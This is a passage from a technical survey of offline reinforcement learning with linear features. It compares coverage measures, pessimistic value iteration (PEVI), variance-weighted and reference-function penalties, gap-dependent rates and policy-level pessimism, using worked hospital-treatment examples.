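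In a one-step problem, the gap arises because errors at different feature vectors can cancel. If the estimated weight on axis 2 is 0.5 too high, the estimate is 0.4 too high at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.4 too low at (0.6, −0.8), so the two errors cancel for a policy that splits evenly between them. With the β of 3.16 calculated earlier for these records, pointwise penalties lower the policy's estimated value by 1.15, whereas a penalty on the whole policy would lower it by 0.19.

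*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) describes a bounded norm of the mean as essentially the weakest coverage assumption in the literature. Algorithms that need only this assumption have to bound the value of a whole policy at once. The assumption also guarantees only that the estimated return is accurate. Jiang and Xie note that making the value function accurate state by state requires something like the relative eigenvalue.

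### A direction the data lack

In the last two rows of the table, the data contain no records on axis 2. The even split still has a norm of the mean of 0.06, because its mean has no component on that axis. The data can therefore determine a comparator's return even when the comparator visits feature vectors outside the span of the data.

By contrast, no algorithm can determine the value of the policy that always chooses (0, 1) from the data. Suppose there are two actions. Action 1 has features (1, 0) and a known mean reward of 0.5. Action 2 has features (0, 1), and its mean reward is 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B. All the records are of action 1, so they have the same distribution in both environments and can't be used to tell A from B.

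Any algorithm must then choose action 2 with the same probability p in both. Its expected loss against the best action is 0.5(1 − p) in environment A and 0.5p in environment B. The two losses add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more, even with unlimited records of action 1. A learner could match the comparator "always choose action 2" by always choosing action 2, but in environment B its expected reward would be 0.5 lower than that of action 1, which the data cover perfectly.

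A pessimistic learner with a valid penalty and enough records chooses action 1. This choice is 0.5 below optimal in A and optimal in B. The learner's guarantee relative to action 1 holds in both.

In the tabular setting, a learner can sometimes outperform the behaviour policy even when the density ratio for the optimal policy is infinite. Suppose the data come from an even mix of two arms with means 0.6 and 0.2, and the best arm is missing. With enough data, a learner can find the arm worth 0.6, while the behaviour policy earns 0.4 on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that no algorithm can guarantee better performance than the behaviour policy when the ratio is infinite. This is true in the worst case, for instance when the behaviour policy always plays the same arm.

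### Covering every policy

Single-policy coverage requires data only about the comparator policy, while all-policy coverage requires data about every policy the learner could choose. Fitted value iteration needs the stronger condition because its loss includes overestimates along the path of the policy it learns, and that policy isn't known in advance. Pessimism removes these overestimates from the loss.

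An example from Jiang and Xie shows that all-policy coverage can be impossible. Suppose each sequence of actions leads to a different state, as in a tree. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths. Under any data distribution, some path has a probability of at most one in a million, so the density ratio for the policy that follows this path is at least a million.

Shared features can avoid this explosion. For low-rank MDPs (linear MDPs whose features may be unknown), Jiang and Xie show that some data distribution keeps every policy's density ratio below d times the number of actions. A real dataset, such as a hospital's records, may not resemble that distribution. For a known feature map, *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) describes all-policy feature coverage as the largest squared norm of the mean feature vector that any policy can produce.

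A common sufficient condition uses the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D, written κ. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) explains that keeping κ above a constant makes the data matrix grow linearly with the number of samples in every feature direction. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, every policy then satisfies

C_eig ≤ 1/κ and expected norm ≤ 1/√(κK).

The eigenvalues of Σ_D add up to at most 1, so κ cannot exceed 1/d. Jin and colleagues assume that the smallest eigenvalue is at least a constant divided by d, which requires the data's coverage to be within a constant factor of the best possible.

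A positive smallest eigenvalue κ and a finite density ratio do not imply each other. Data collected by the comparator itself have a density ratio of 1, but κ is zero if the comparator's feature vectors do not span the feature space. If the comparator picks an action that is missing from the data, the density ratio is infinite, but κ can still be positive.

The smallest eigenvalue can also understate coverage. In the hospital example, it is zero at step 2 for any number of records, because the coordinates for operating and waiting are used only at step 1. No policy can visit those directions at step 2, so the data does not need to cover them. Dropping the unused coordinates gives κ = 0.0065 and a bound on C_eig of 155. With doses between 0 and 1, the largest value any policy can reach is 67, at the full dose. The bound is more than twice as large because no dose produces the worst direction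 in the feature space.

Che notes that in supervised learning, a lower bound on κ and a correct linear model are enough to learn from a reasonable amount of data. They may not be enough in reinforcement learning, because the regression targets also have to be linear.

### The policy that made the data

Current practice is often the most useful comparator. A hospital might accept a new treatment rule that falls short of the optimum, but not one that does much worse than its own doctors. If the records are independent trajectories from one behaviour policy, they always cover that policy, and the proof requires no eigenvalue assumption.

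Start with the records themselves. Since Σᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ = Λ − λI, their squared norms satisfy

Σᵢ φᵢᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ = trace(Λ⁻¹(Λ − λI)) ≤ d.

The average squared norm is therefore at most d/K, and the average norm at most √(d/K), in every dataset, however the collector chose the actions. These averages slightly understate the norms to expect on a new trajectory, because each record is part of the data used to compute its own norm.

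To correct for that, imagine one more trajectory from the same policy and add its features to the matrix. All K + 1 trajectories are now interchangeable, so the new one's squared norm has an expected value of at most d/(K + 1). If x is its squared norm without the addition, the squared norm with it is x/(1 + x). With λ = 1 and features of length at most 1, x is at most 1, so taking the new trajectory out again at most doubles the squared norm. Averaged over datasets, the behaviour policy's expected norm is thus at most

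√(2d/(K + 1)),

and the extra factor of √2 fades when the individual norms are small.

With a valid penalty, PEVI's average loss relative to the behaviour policy is at most 2βH√(2d/(K + 1)), plus ξH to account for datasets in which the bounds fail. For the theorem's β, this is of order d^(3/2)H²/√K, up to logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues obtain the same rate relative to the optimal policy when the data are well explored, but the bound relative to the behaviour policy requires no exploration.

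However, the bound guarantees "never much worse" only when K is large. With d = H = 10, c = 1 and a million trajectories, the first term is 42, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 10. The term falls to 1 at about 2.4 billion trajectories.

The result also depends on how the data arose:

- The trajectories must be independent and come from one fixed policy. If a hospital tries a new drug on its last patient only, and the drug has its own feature, the norm for that drug is 0.71 however many earlier records there are.
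- The initial states must come from the distribution on which the hospital will use the new policy. The bound is an average over that distribution, so it says little about a rare type of patient.
- The penalty must be valid, which in the theorem requires a linear MDP and a large enough β.

The data can come from several doctors if the hospital assigns patients to them at random. The records then cover each doctor's decisions in proportion to their share of the patients. The bound for a doctor who treated a tenth of the patients is about √10, or 3.2, times as large as the bound for the whole group. With enough data, PEVI can therefore learn a policy that performs at least nearly as well as the best doctor, not just the average one.

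The comparator can also do better than every trajectory in the data. Coverage is a condition on each step separately, so the comparator can combine an early decision from some trajectories with a later one from others. In the hospital's records, the doctors' mix of treatments has a true expected return of 0.606, while the policy PEVI learned, which always operates, has 0.62.

### What an analyst can compute

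The analyst can use Λ to compute the elliptical norm of any given feature vector, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D, and the average norm over the records. If the analyst can also search over all possible features, as with the doses, the largest norm at each step gives a bound that holds for every policy, and computing it requires no knowledge of the dynamics.

The four measures for a particular comparator are harder to compute because they depend on which states that policy visits. At step 1, the recorded initial states and the comparator's action probabilities are enough to estimate both norms and the relative eigenvalue. The density ratio also requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which hospitals rarely record. From step 2 onward, all four measures depend on the unknown transition law. If the comparator is the optimal policy, the analyst doesn't know its actions either.

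In a linear MDP, the comparator's mean features at the next step are a linear function of the current features, so an analyst can estimate them by regression, one step at a time. However, ridge regression predicts zero for a direction with no records. A comparator that takes an untried action at step 1 may therefore appear to have a mean feature vector of zero at step 2, which looks perfectly covered. The large norm at step 1 indicates the missing coverage, and the norms at later steps are unreliable after that.

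Steier (2025) recommends in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* estimating density ratios and ridge leverage scores (squared elliptical norms) before deploying a policy. Computing leverage scores for the new policy's actions at recorded states can reveal unfamiliar actions, but not unfamiliar states that only the new policy would reach.

Jiang and Xie consider estimating each policy's value and subtracting an error bar based on its density ratio, but they reject this approach because the ratio is unknown. PEVI avoids the problem by computing penalties from Λ alone. Some other methods need a coverage bound as an input, including the algorithm in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*. Neu and Okolo (2024) later removed that requirement in *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent*.

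An analyst can bound the learned policy's suboptimality without measuring any comparator's coverage. Running value iteration with the penalty added instead of subtracted gives an upper bound on the optimal value, provided the penalties are also valid for that run. For the hospital with β = 1, the upper bound is 1.08 and PEVI's lower bound is 0.55, so the learned policy is at most 0.54 below the best one. Nearly all of that gap comes from the full dose, which nobody has tried.

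## Tighter penalties from variance and value gaps

PEVI's penalty is larger than it needs to be because it treats every transition as equally noisy and because its proof has to cover every value function the algorithm could produce. Removing both sources of excess gives a guarantee that matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but the proofs then require data in every feature direction. Even with the standard penalty, the loss can shrink faster than 1/√K if the best action's value exceeds the others' by a clear margin.

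### Weighting records by their noise

The regression target varies little after actions whose likely next states have similar values, but it varies a lot when the next state might be worth either 0 or 8. PEVI gives both kinds of record the same weight, and its β includes a factor of H to cover the noisiest targets.

Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, divide each record's squared error by an estimate of its variance. Their algorithm, variance-aware pessimistic value iteration (VAPVI), finds the weights w that minimise

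Σ_τ (rₕ^τ + V̂ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁^τ) − φ(sₕ^τ,aₕ^τ)ᵀw)² / σ̂ₕ²(sₕ^τ,aₕ^τ) + λ‖w‖².

Here σ̂ₕ²(s,a) is the estimated variance of V̂ₕ₊₁(s′), raised to 1 if it is smaller. The covariance matrix becomes

Λ̃ₕ = Σ_τ φφᵀ/σ̂ₕ² + λI,

and the penalty is of order √d·√(φᵀΛ̃ₕ⁻¹φ) + H³√d/K. The factor H disappears from the main term because noise divided by its standard deviation has a variance of about 1. A Bernstein-type version of the self-normalised bound, which depends mainly on the variance of the noise and not on its largest possible size, then gives a multiplier of order √d.

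Suppose that H = 10 and d = 2, and that each of two actions has its own indicator feature and 100 records. Action A leads with equal probability to a state worth 3 or 5, and action B to a state worth 0 or 8. Both have a mean value of 4, but the variance is 1 for A and 16 for B. The table ignores λ, constants and logarithms, so the multiplier is H√d = 14.1 without weights and √d = 1.41 with them.

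| Action | Norm, unweighted | Lower bound | Norm, weighted | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4 − 1.41 = 2.59 | 0.1 | 4 − 0.14 = 3.86 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 − 1.41 = 2.59 | 0.4 | 4 − 0.57 = 3.43 |

The unweighted penalty leaves the actions tied, but the weighted penalty ranks A higher because the records determine its mean more precisely. When there are more kinds of transition than features, the weights also change the estimates, because the fit follows the reliable records more closely.

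The variances are unknown but easy to estimate in a linear MDP. The expected value of any function of the next state s′ is linear in φ, so the mean of V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) and the mean of its square are too. VAPVI estimates both by ridge regression on a second, independent dataset, then subtracts the square of the estimated mean of V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) from the estimated mean of its square.

With one indicator feature per state-action pair, the weights reduce the guarantee's dependence on the horizon from H² to H^(3/2). PEVI's bound sums H terms, each with a factor of H. The weighted bound replaces that factor with σₕ, the standard deviation of the next value. By the law of total variance, the variances along the optimal path sum to at most the variance of the return, which is at most H². The H standard deviations therefore sum to at most √(H · H²) = H^(3/2).

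In a deterministic environment, every variance is zero, so the floor of 1 makes Λ̃ₕ equal to the ordinary covariance matrix Λₕ, and the main term still shrinks like 1/√K. Yin and colleagues say that the loss shrinks like 1/K in this case, but their calculation leaves out the floor.

Their theorem also requires √d to exceed ξ, the largest possible deviation of a target from its mean, in units of σ. They describe this as milder than an earlier requirement that d ≥ H, since most targets fall within a few standard deviations of their mean. But ξ is a maximum over all next states and all value functions between 0 and H. If some next state has probability 1/H² or less, a function worth H there and 0 elsewhere has a variance of at most 1 and a deviation of nearly H. The condition then requires d to be about H² or more.

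For features with no negative coordinates, the paper proposes a smaller penalty, with a guarantee that depends on the norm of the comparator's mean features. The penalty's main term is φᵀ|Λ̃ₕ⁻¹u|, where u = Σ_τ φ(y − φᵀŵ)/σ̂² sums the features multiplied by their weighted residuals, and |·| is the coordinatewise absolute value. Because ŵ minimises the ridge objective, u equals λŵ. The whole penalty is therefore of order 1/K, while the regression error is typically of order 1/√K, so the penalty is too small to bound the error when K is large.

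### Using the optimal value function as a reference

VAPVI's proof does not use a cover of the possible value functions. Xiong, Zhong and colleagues, in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that this implicitly assumes the records at different steps are independent, which they are not in real trajectories. They avoid both this assumption and the extra √d in PEVI's multiplier by comparing V̂ₕ₊₁ with the optimal value function V⋆ₕ₊₁.

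For any function V, write B̂ₕV for the regression estimate of BₕV. Write P̂ₕf and Pₕf for the estimated and true expectations of f(s′). Both backups are a reward part plus a part linear in V, so the error splits exactly:

B̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ − BₕV̂ₕ₊₁ = (B̂ₕV⋆ₕ₊₁ − BₕV⋆ₕ₊₁) + (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)(V̂ₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁).

1. V⋆ₕ₊₁ is unknown, but it does not depend on the data. The self-normalised bound for a fixed function therefore covers the first term, with a multiplier of order √d·H.
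2. V̂ₕ₊₁ does depend on the data, so the second term still needs a cover, which costs a factor d in place of √d. But this noise is proportional to the size of V̂ₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁. If the difference is at most R at every state, the multiplier is of order dR.
3. Working backward from the end of the episode bounds R. Both functions are zero after step H. At each earlier step, pessimism keeps V̂ₕ below V⋆ₕ, and the gap between them grows by at most twice the largest penalty. If κ is the smallest eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ] under the behaviour policy, every elliptical norm is at most of order 1/√(κK). After H steps, R is of order √d·H²/√(κK).
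4. The multiplier for the second term is then of order d^(3/2)H²/√(κK). This is no larger than √d·H once K reaches d²H²/κ.

The induction in step 3 first bounds the noise for every function in the cover that lies within R of V⋆ₕ₊₁, then uses the fact that V̂ₕ₊₁ is probably one of them. Conditioning on V̂ₕ₊₁ being close to V⋆ₕ₊₁ from the start would change the distribution of the records at step h, so the noise there might no longer have mean zero.

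The resulting algorithm, LinPEVI-ADV, is PEVI with β smaller by a factor of √d. It never computes V⋆, which appears only in the proof. If the feature map takes only M values, a union bound over those values replaces √d with √(log M). Given the recorded features, the noise in V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) is independent across trajectories, so an ordinary concentration inequality is enough for each feature value.

LinPEVI-ADV+ adds variance weights. It runs LinPEVI-ADV on a separate dataset to estimate the variances, then runs the weighted regression on the main one. Every guarantee in the table below is a multiplier times Σₕ E_π⋆[√(φᵀA⁻¹φ)], where A is the matrix listed. Λ̃⋆ₕ is the weighted matrix with the true variances of V⋆ₕ₊₁, again floored at 1. The last two columns omit constants and logarithms.

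| Result | Multiplier | Matrix A | Minimum K | K for d = H = 10, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEVI | dH | Λₕ | none | none |
| LinPEVI-ADV | √d·H | Λₕ | d²H²/κ | 10⁵ |
| LinPEVI-ADV+ | √d | Λ̃⋆ₕ | d²H⁶/κ | 10⁹ |
| VAPVI, independent steps | √d | Λ̃⋆ₕ | at least dH¹²/κ⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | √d | Λ̃⋆ₕ | d⁴ | 10⁴ |

LinPEVI-ADV+ matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Yin and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for K above a constant times d³, but theirs uses the norm of the optimal policy's mean features instead of the expected norm. The norm of the mean is never larger than the expected norm, so their result leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds that the first lower bound closes.

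*Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the weighted regression to nonlinear function classes. *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends it to planning for the worst environment near the one that produced the data.

### What the smaller penalties require

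PEVI's theorem holds for any compliant dataset. All three newer algorithms require κ > 0, which is a form of all-policy coverage.

The reason lies in step 3 of the argument above. R is the largest difference between V̂ₕ₊₁ and V⋆ₕ₊₁ over all states, including states the optimal policy never visits. Suppose one such state has a feature direction of its own, with no records in the data. Its penalised value may be zero while its true value is close to H. R is then close to H, the multiplier for the second term is again of order dH, and the improvement disappears. This proof therefore requires records in that direction, even though they have no bearing on how well the optimal policy performs.

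The larger threshold for LinPEVI-ADV+ comes from its variance estimates. To avoid overestimating the variances, the algorithm subtracts a correction of order dH³/√(κK) from each estimate. For d = H = 10, κ = 0.1 and a million trajectories, the correction is about 32, but a value between 0 and 10 has a variance of at most 25. Every estimate would drop to the floor of 1, making all the weights equal. The correction falls to 1 when K = d²H⁶/κ, which is a billion trajectories in this example.

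Constants raise these thresholds further. For d = H = 10, the second term in the published induction for LinPEVI-ADV becomes small enough at about 7 billion trajectories, compared with 100,000 when constants are ignored. For the same d and H, one of VAPVI's four lower limits on K is 96²·dH¹²/κ⁵ times a logarithm, which is more than 5 × 10²³.

In the hospital example, κ is 0.0065 after dropping the unused coordinates. With d = 5 and H = 2, the thresholds in the table are about 15,000 records for LinPEVI-ADV and 250,000 for LinPEVI-ADV+, compared with the 320 available. The thresholds are this high because only 20 patients received the half dose, even though the optimal policy operates on everyone.

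Yin and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that their guarantee holds against every comparator policy at once. They note that a weaker condition should be enough for the optimal policy alone. Xiong and colleagues say they need the assumption to use variance information, which seems difficult otherwise. Under this assumption, fitted value iteration without a penalty would also succeed with enough data, but it would lack a guarantee that depends mainly on the comparator's path.

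### When one action is clearly best

A learner does not need accurate values if it can rank the actions correctly. The gap of an action is V⋆ₕ(s) − Q⋆ₕ(s,a), and Δ is the smallest positive gap at any state and step. In the hospital example, Δ = 0.02, the difference in value between operating and waiting.

*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) uses the gap to obtain a rate of 1/K. Its algorithm runs PEVI on no trajectories, then on the first one, then on the first two, and so on, and deploys one of the K resulting policies at random. It considers only actions that the behaviour policy might take, so the learner has to know which actions those are. At the hospital, this would rule out the full dose. The data may be collected adaptively.

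Let 1/M be the smallest positive probability with which the behaviour policy visits any state-action pair at a given step. If the data cover the optimal policy, the expected loss is at most of order

d³H⁵M³/(ΔK),

ignoring logarithms. (The paper's closing discussion has H² where the theorem has H⁵.)

A policy's loss is the expected sum of the gaps of the actions it takes, and each gap is either zero or at least Δ. PEVI's error bound implies that at most c/x² of the K policies can choose an action with a gap of x or more, where c depends on K only through logarithms. The proof groups the gaps into ranges from Δ to 2Δ, from 2Δ to 4Δ, and so on. The range starting at x contributes at most 2x · c/x² = 2c/x, so this bound halves from each range to the next. The total over all K policies is therefore at most 4c/Δ, and dividing by K gives the rate.

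The gaps in this argument are measured along the learned policies' paths, but the data were collected along the behaviour policy's. The factor M converts one into the other for every policy that stays within the recorded actions. If the behaviour policy can visit N state-action pairs at some step, the least likely pair has a probability of at most 1/N, so M is at least N, although Nguyen-Tang and colleagues describe the bound as independent of the number of states. With the forty laboratory readings from the earlier example, M could be as large as 10⁴⁰, and sharing features across patients would not reduce it.

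Online learning has a similar dependence on the gap. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) prove in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the total expected loss over K episodes is at least of order dH³ log K/Δ in the worst case, or dH³ log K/(ΔK) per episode.

### As the gap shrinks

The bound grows without limit as the value gap Δ approaches zero, but the loss does not, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal actions reduces the value only slightly. For example, if two arms have 100 pulls each and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the pessimistic and greedy rules choose the same arm because the counts are equal.

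| Gap Δ | Chance of choosing the worse arm | Expected loss | 1/(ΔK), with K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The loss is largest at a gap of about 0.1, which is close to the standard error of each arm's estimate. For smaller gaps, a bound that does not depend on the gap is more informative. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove such a bound, of order d^(3/2)H²M/√K, under the same coverage conditions and with no assumption on κ.

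The gap-dependent bound is smaller than the other only when K exceeds d³H⁶M⁴/Δ². For the hospital, M = 16 because a sixteenth of the patients got the half dose, and the threshold is about 1.3 trillion records. At that threshold, both bounds equal Δ/(HM), or 0.0006. Halving the gap would quadruple the threshold.

The paper also gives a lower bound of order H²C/(ΔK), where C bounds the density ratio for the optimal policy, and concludes that the rate is optimal in K and Δ up to logarithms. But the theorem allows the MDP to depend on K, so the gap in the hard case can shrink as the data grow. The theorem therefore does not show that the loss must fall as slowly as 1/K when the gap is fixed. In the two-armed example with Δ = 0.5, doubling the data reduces the expected loss from 0.0001 to about 0.0000001.

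### Zero loss after finitely many episodes

Choices between separate actions make it possible to learn an exactly optimal policy from finite data. Once the errors are too small to reverse any ranking, more accuracy changes nothing. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy learned from at least k⋆ trajectories has zero suboptimality. Besides the earlier conditions, they assume that:

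- the optimal action is unique in every state the optimal policy reaches
- the features of optimal actions in states the behaviour policy reaches lie in the span of the optimal policy's own features at that step.

Under the second condition, records along the optimal path determine the value of the best action in every state the behaviour policy visits. After k trajectories, the learned action's gap in any such state is therefore at most of order 1/√k. Once this bound falls below Δ, the gap must be zero.

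The hospital example does not satisfy the second condition. At step 2, the optimal policy reaches only patients who have had the operation, so its features span only one coordinate. The doctors also saw patients who had waited, and the best choice for them, no drug, has features outside that span. The condition would hold if some patients could not have surgery, because the optimal policy would then reach waiting patients too.

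The threshold k⋆ does not depend on K, but it can be very large. It includes a factor of at least 1/Δ² and the product of the values of M at all H steps. If M is 10 at each of ten steps, that product is ten billion. There is also a small probability that the dataset is unlucky and the guarantee fails, so the expected loss may be above zero for every finite K.

### Where a small gap is expensive

In a linear MDP, a learner that fails to detect a small gap loses about that much value. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that with a general function class the loss can be constant, even if the class contains Q⋆ and the greedy backup of each of its functions.

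Their example begins with a choice between two actions whose mean rewards are ½ and ½ + Δ. Each leads through one of many intermediate states to a final choice. After the better action, the only final action in the data earns 1. After the other, that action earns 0, and the best reward, again 1, comes from an action missing from the data. Another missing action earns −2, so trying an unrecorded action is risky.

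The optimal value is 1 at every intermediate state, so the value functions do not reveal which states are safe. If there are many intermediate states and the records are separate transitions, the same state rarely appears both as the outcome of a first action and as the start of a later record. Until the learner detects the difference of Δ in the first reward, it can only guess, and a guess loses about ½ on average. Reducing the loss to ε takes at least on the order of

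(1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²)

records, where S is the number of states. For ε = 0.1, Δ = 0.01 and at least 100 million states, that is about 100,000 records before constants. The data cover the optimal policy throughout, with a density ratio of at most 2.

PEVI avoids this problem in a linear MDP because the backup of its own penalised values is also linear in φ. It can therefore estimate how much each first action is worth to a learner that uses only the recorded final action. The four functions in the example represent only optimal values, which differ between first actions only by Δ.

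## Lower bounds on a whole policy's value

Policy-level pessimism accounts for the cancellation of errors at different states, which PEVI's pointwise penalties ignore. For each policy, it keeps every value function that fits the data well enough and uses the lowest return that any of them predicts. It then chooses the policy whose lowest predicted return is highest.

This can lead to a different choice. Suppose two types of patient, A and B, arrive equally often, and a hospital can give either of two treatments. Treatment 1 has features (0.6, 0.8) for type A and (0.6, −0.8) for type B. Treatment 2 has features (0.5, 0) for both. The hospital's records give Λ = diag(101, 5) and estimated weights (0.8, 0). The true weights are (0.8, 0.4), and β is set to 1 for illustration.

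| Policy | Estimate | Bound from pointwise penalties | Policy-level bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 for everyone | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Treatment 2 for everyone | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 for type A only | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Treatment 1 for type B only | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

PEVI gives everyone treatment 2, while the policy-level rule gives everyone treatment 1, which is worth 0.08 more on average. The uncertain second weight cancels out of treatment 1's average value but still affects its value to each type of patient, which is 0.80 for type A and 0.16 for type B. If the hospital later saw only type B patients, the policy-level choice would be worth 0.24 less than PEVI's.

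In the earlier hospital example, the two approaches give identical bounds, because each deterministic policy there visits a single feature vector at each step.

### Which value functions to keep

Fix a policy π. A candidate value function consists of weights w₁, …, w_H, with zero value after step H. To check it at step h, give each record the target r + Qₕ₊₁(s′,π), where Qₕ₊₁(s′,π) is the average of φ(s′,a)ᵀwₕ₊₁ over π's actions. Let ŵₕ be the ridge regression fit to these targets. The rule keeps the candidate if

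(wₕ − ŵₕ)ᵀΛₕ(wₕ − ŵₕ) ≤ α² at every step h.

When α = 0, the only remaining candidate is the ordinary estimate of π's value. Jiang and Xie call the procedure that computes it fitted-Q evaluation.

The left-hand side is the ridge loss of wₕ minus the smallest loss possible with the same targets. Using the loss itself would favour the wrong functions. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states, worth 0 and 1. A correct candidate predicts ½ and has a mean squared error of ¼, because the targets vary. A candidate that wrongly values both states at ½ also predicts ½, but its error is zero. Subtracting the smallest loss gives both candidates zero at this step, and the wrong one then fails at the next step, where its values disagree with the rewards.

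### Why the cost is the norm of the mean

The argument requires policy completeness, which means that the backup of a linear function under any policy in the class is also linear. It also requires the regression to be accurate for all such functions and policies at once. Specifically, with high probability, (ŵₕ − w̃ₕ)ᵀΛₕ(ŵₕ − w̃ₕ) must be at most α² for all of them, where w̃ₕ denotes the weights of the true backup.

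The true value function of π is its own backup, so its weights pass the test at every step and remain among the candidates. The lowest return among the remaining candidates is therefore at most the true return, which makes it a valid lower bound.

Now let π̂ be the chosen policy, π any comparator in the class, and L(π) the lowest return predicted for π. Since L(π̂) is a valid bound and π̂ maximises L,

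V^π − V^π̂ ≤ V^π − L(π̂) ≤ V^π − L(π).

Only the comparator remains on the right. Let w be the candidate that predicts L(π), and let uₕ = wₕ − w̃ₕ be its distance from its own backup. Adding up the gaps along π's trajectories gives

V^π − L(π) = −Σₕ E_π[φ(sₕ,aₕ)ᵀuₕ] = −Σₕ φ̄ₕᵀuₕ,

where φ̄ₕ is the mean feature vector of π at step h. The expectation reaches the features alone because uₕ is the same vector in every state. Both wₕ and w̃ₕ lie within α of ŵₕ in the norm defined by Λₕ, so uₕ has length at most 2α in that norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

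V^π − V^π̂ ≤ 2α Σₕ √(φ̄ₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ̄ₕ).

PEVI's guarantee has the expected norm at each step instead.

The multiplier α is also smaller, because every candidate is linear and the proof does not have to cover the matrix in PEVI's penalty. The proof must still cover the policies, but a softmax policy, which takes action a with probability proportional to exp(φ(s,a)ᵀθ), has only d parameters per step. The logarithm of the cover's size therefore grows like d, and α is of order √d·H when values range up to H. The reference-function argument of the previous section also removes a factor of √d, but it requires records in every feature direction.

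### Bellman-consistent pessimism

Xie, Cheng and colleagues introduced this approach in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They discount rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, and work with independent transitions instead of whole trajectories. Their method can use any class F of value functions, such as neural networks, and needs no penalty formula. They assume that F contains the value function of every policy in the class Π and satisfies the corresponding completeness condition, at least approximately.

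For a finite class with no approximation error, they keep every function whose average excess squared error is at most

ε = 139V²log(|F||Π|/δ)/n,

where V is the largest possible value and n the number of transitions. The constant matters in practice. With V = 1 and a logarithm of 50, ε exceeds 1 until n reaches 6,950. Until then, every function passes the test, and the rule has no basis for ranking policies. It takes about 695,000 transitions to bring ε down to 0.01.

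The guarantee remains useful when the data cover a comparator policy only partly. The proof splits the comparator's visits into a covered share and a remainder. The covered share contributes an error of order √(C/n), where C measures how much Bellman errors can grow from the data to that share. The remainder contributes only as much error as the functions that haven't been ruled out disagree there. The analyst doesn't have to choose the split, whereas some earlier algorithms required a threshold on density ratios, which is hard to tune without running the policy.

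For linear functions, the bound on the loss is of order

(V/(1 − γ)) · √(d/n) · E_π[√(φᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ)],

ignoring logarithms, where Σ_D is the average of φφᵀ over the data. Translated to this setting, PEVI's bound has d in place of √d. The loss bound is therefore smaller by a factor of √d, and the number of records needed for a given accuracy falls by a factor of d. This is the O(d) gain in sample complexity that Xie and colleagues claim for small, finite action sets. With 100 features, it means a bound 10 times smaller, or 100 times less data.

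The original proof of this gain used greedy policies and contained a mistake. Correcting the mistake would have added a factor that depends on the number of actions. A later version of *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses softmax policies instead, which restores the logarithmic dependence on the number of actions. The best softmax policy is nearly optimal if its parameters are allowed to be large enough, but the data must then cover that policy instead of the optimal one.

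The theorem still contains the expected norm because its proof takes the absolute value of the error at each state before averaging. Taking the absolute value after averaging, as in the derivation above, gives the norm of the mean.

### A quadratic program and softmax updates

Choosing the best policy this way requires evaluating every policy separately, which is impossible for all but the smallest policy classes. Xie and colleagues therefore also give a practical algorithm, which starts from a uniformly random policy π₁ and repeats two steps for T rounds.

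1. Find the function fₜ that minimises f(s₀,πₜ) + ω·E(f,πₜ), where s₀ is the initial state, E is the average excess squared error and ω is a fixed weight.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηfₜ(s,a)) and rescale, which gives πₜ₊₁.

At deployment, the algorithm picks one of the T policies at random at the start of each episode.

With linear functions, step 1 minimises a quadratic in d weights. Let B be the average of φ(s,a)φ(s′,π)ᵀ over the data, b the average of φ(s,a)r, and φ₀ = φ(s₀,π), where φ(s,π) averages the features over π's actions. If Σ_D and A = I − γΣ_D⁻¹B are invertible, the solution is

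θ = A⁻¹Σ_D⁻¹b − A⁻¹Σ_D⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀφ₀/(2ω).

The first term is least-squares temporal difference learning, a standard linear estimate of a policy's value. The second is the pessimism. At the initial state, it lowers the estimated return by

mᵀΣ_D⁻¹m/(2ω), with m = (A⁻¹)ᵀφ₀.

The matrix Σ_D⁻¹B predicts the next step's mean features from the current ones. When the series converges, A⁻¹ = I + γΣ_D⁻¹B + γ²(Σ_D⁻¹B)² + …, so m is the estimated discounted sum of the policy's mean features. The penalty is the squared norm of a mean feature vector, and computing it doesn't require knowing the transition law.

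The easier computation has a weaker guarantee. The bound on the loss shrinks like n^(−1/5) for general function classes and n^(−1/3) for linear ones, compared with n^(−1/2) for the exhaustive search. Halving the bound takes about 32, 8 and 4 times as much data, respectively.

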